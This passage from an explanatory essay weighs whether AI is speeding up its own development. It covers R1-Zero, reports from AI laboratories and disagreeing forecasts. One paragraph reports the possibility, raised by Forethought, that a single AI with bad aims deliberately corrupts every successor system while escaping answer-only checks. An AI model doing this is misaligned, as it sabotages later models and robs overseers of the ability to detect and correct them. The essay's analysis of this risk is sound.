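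Finally, choosing the recipe took research skill, though the evidence on how much is mixed. Other researchers found nearly the same recipe independently, so it didn't take a unique insight, but the basic idea was about two years old before anyone used it to produce long, self-correcting reasoning at a large scale. The skill was in knowing which simple idea to pursue, at what size, and how long to let the answers run. In principle an AI system could replace some of that judgment with a very large number of experiments, and Sutton's essay gives some reason to expect that it will.

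Lambert thinks that running many copies of a model won't be enough, because copies tend to propose the same ideas. 10,000 of them are therefore much less useful than 10,000 different researchers. Lambert also doubts that many people could think up 300 to 400 worthwhile tasks a day for their agents, and expects the models to have the same problem.

If a developer can improve a model without understanding it, the same training can also change the model in ways the developer doesn't notice. *When AI Builds Itself* treats the loop mainly as a way for errors to pass from one generation to the next. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* raises a worse possibility, that a single AI with bad aims could deliberately corrupt all the systems that come after it. A verifier that checks only answers to mathematics problems would catch neither. So understanding the weights may matter more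 for finding out what else the training changed than for improving the model.

### What the companies report

By late 2026, the large AI companies were using AI heavily in their own research. Schlak reports that AI writes more than 80% of the code for AI systems at Anthropic, but that developers have to check it line by line. Willison (2026) points to OpenAI's account of how its researchers use coding agents, whose use there grew rapidly in 2026. In tests, AI systems had improved small pieces of code that affect how quickly a model trains, but none could yet produce a complete, improved copy of itself.

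None of this shows whether AI is speeding up AI progress. The newsletter Turing Post asks whether the gains from one round of research make the next round more effective. Google DeepMind has given two answers, a few weeks apart.

In October 2026 Google reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of Google's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

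In a Financial Times interview on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI systems help researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug new models. Kavukcuoglu also credited this work for a faster release schedule, with four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. He did not claim that the process runs without people.

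The two accounts are hard to reconcile completely, since both cover the start of the Gemini 4 series. They differ partly because they measure different things. Four releases in five weeks is fast, but a company can release models more often without improving them faster. "Recursive self-improvement" is also a loose term. Forethought's definition includes cases where the gains soon fade, and Kavukcuoglu uses it to cover AI that assists human researchers. Such AI could help them a great deal without changing the rate of progress much. The October report is better evidence about that rate because it compares a measurement over time, while the interview gives one executive's judgment. But the report could miss a recent change, since help that researchers received in the autumn may not appear in a finished model for months.

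Amdahl's law, which Lambert borrows from computer engineering, explains how AI could write most of the code but change the overall pace so little. Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time in a research project and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 0.70 + 0.03 = 0.73 of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.4. Even instant coding would raise the speed-up only to 1 / 0.70, or about 1.43. The rest of the time goes on choosing what to try, waiting for experiments and judging the results, which also needed people in the R1-Zero project. If computing power for experiments was already the main limit, the gain would be smaller still.

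### Forecasters disagree

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its dates forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). Its authors think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development down. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects progress to take longer. In a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

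Computer scientist Jeff Clune told Schlak in July that there was roughly a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five. Clune compares the field to image generation a decade ago, when the results were poor but about to improve quickly. He co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a startup that has raised more than $650 million to build such systems, so he has a financial interest in being right. These forecasts also concern different events, so their dates aren't directly comparable. An AI could replace the best researchers at a laboratory years before it had automated everything else.

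R1-Zero removes one reason to expect a long wait for a self-reinforcing loop, the belief that an AI must first learn to read its own weights. It is little evidence of how quickly AI systems will learn to choose good experiments or judge the results. A laboratory could provide better evidence by publishing its capability index over several generations of models, along with the computing power each one used and the share of research decisions that people made. If capability rose faster from one generation to the next while computing power grew at its usual rate and people made fewer of the decisions, the case for such a loop would be much stronger.
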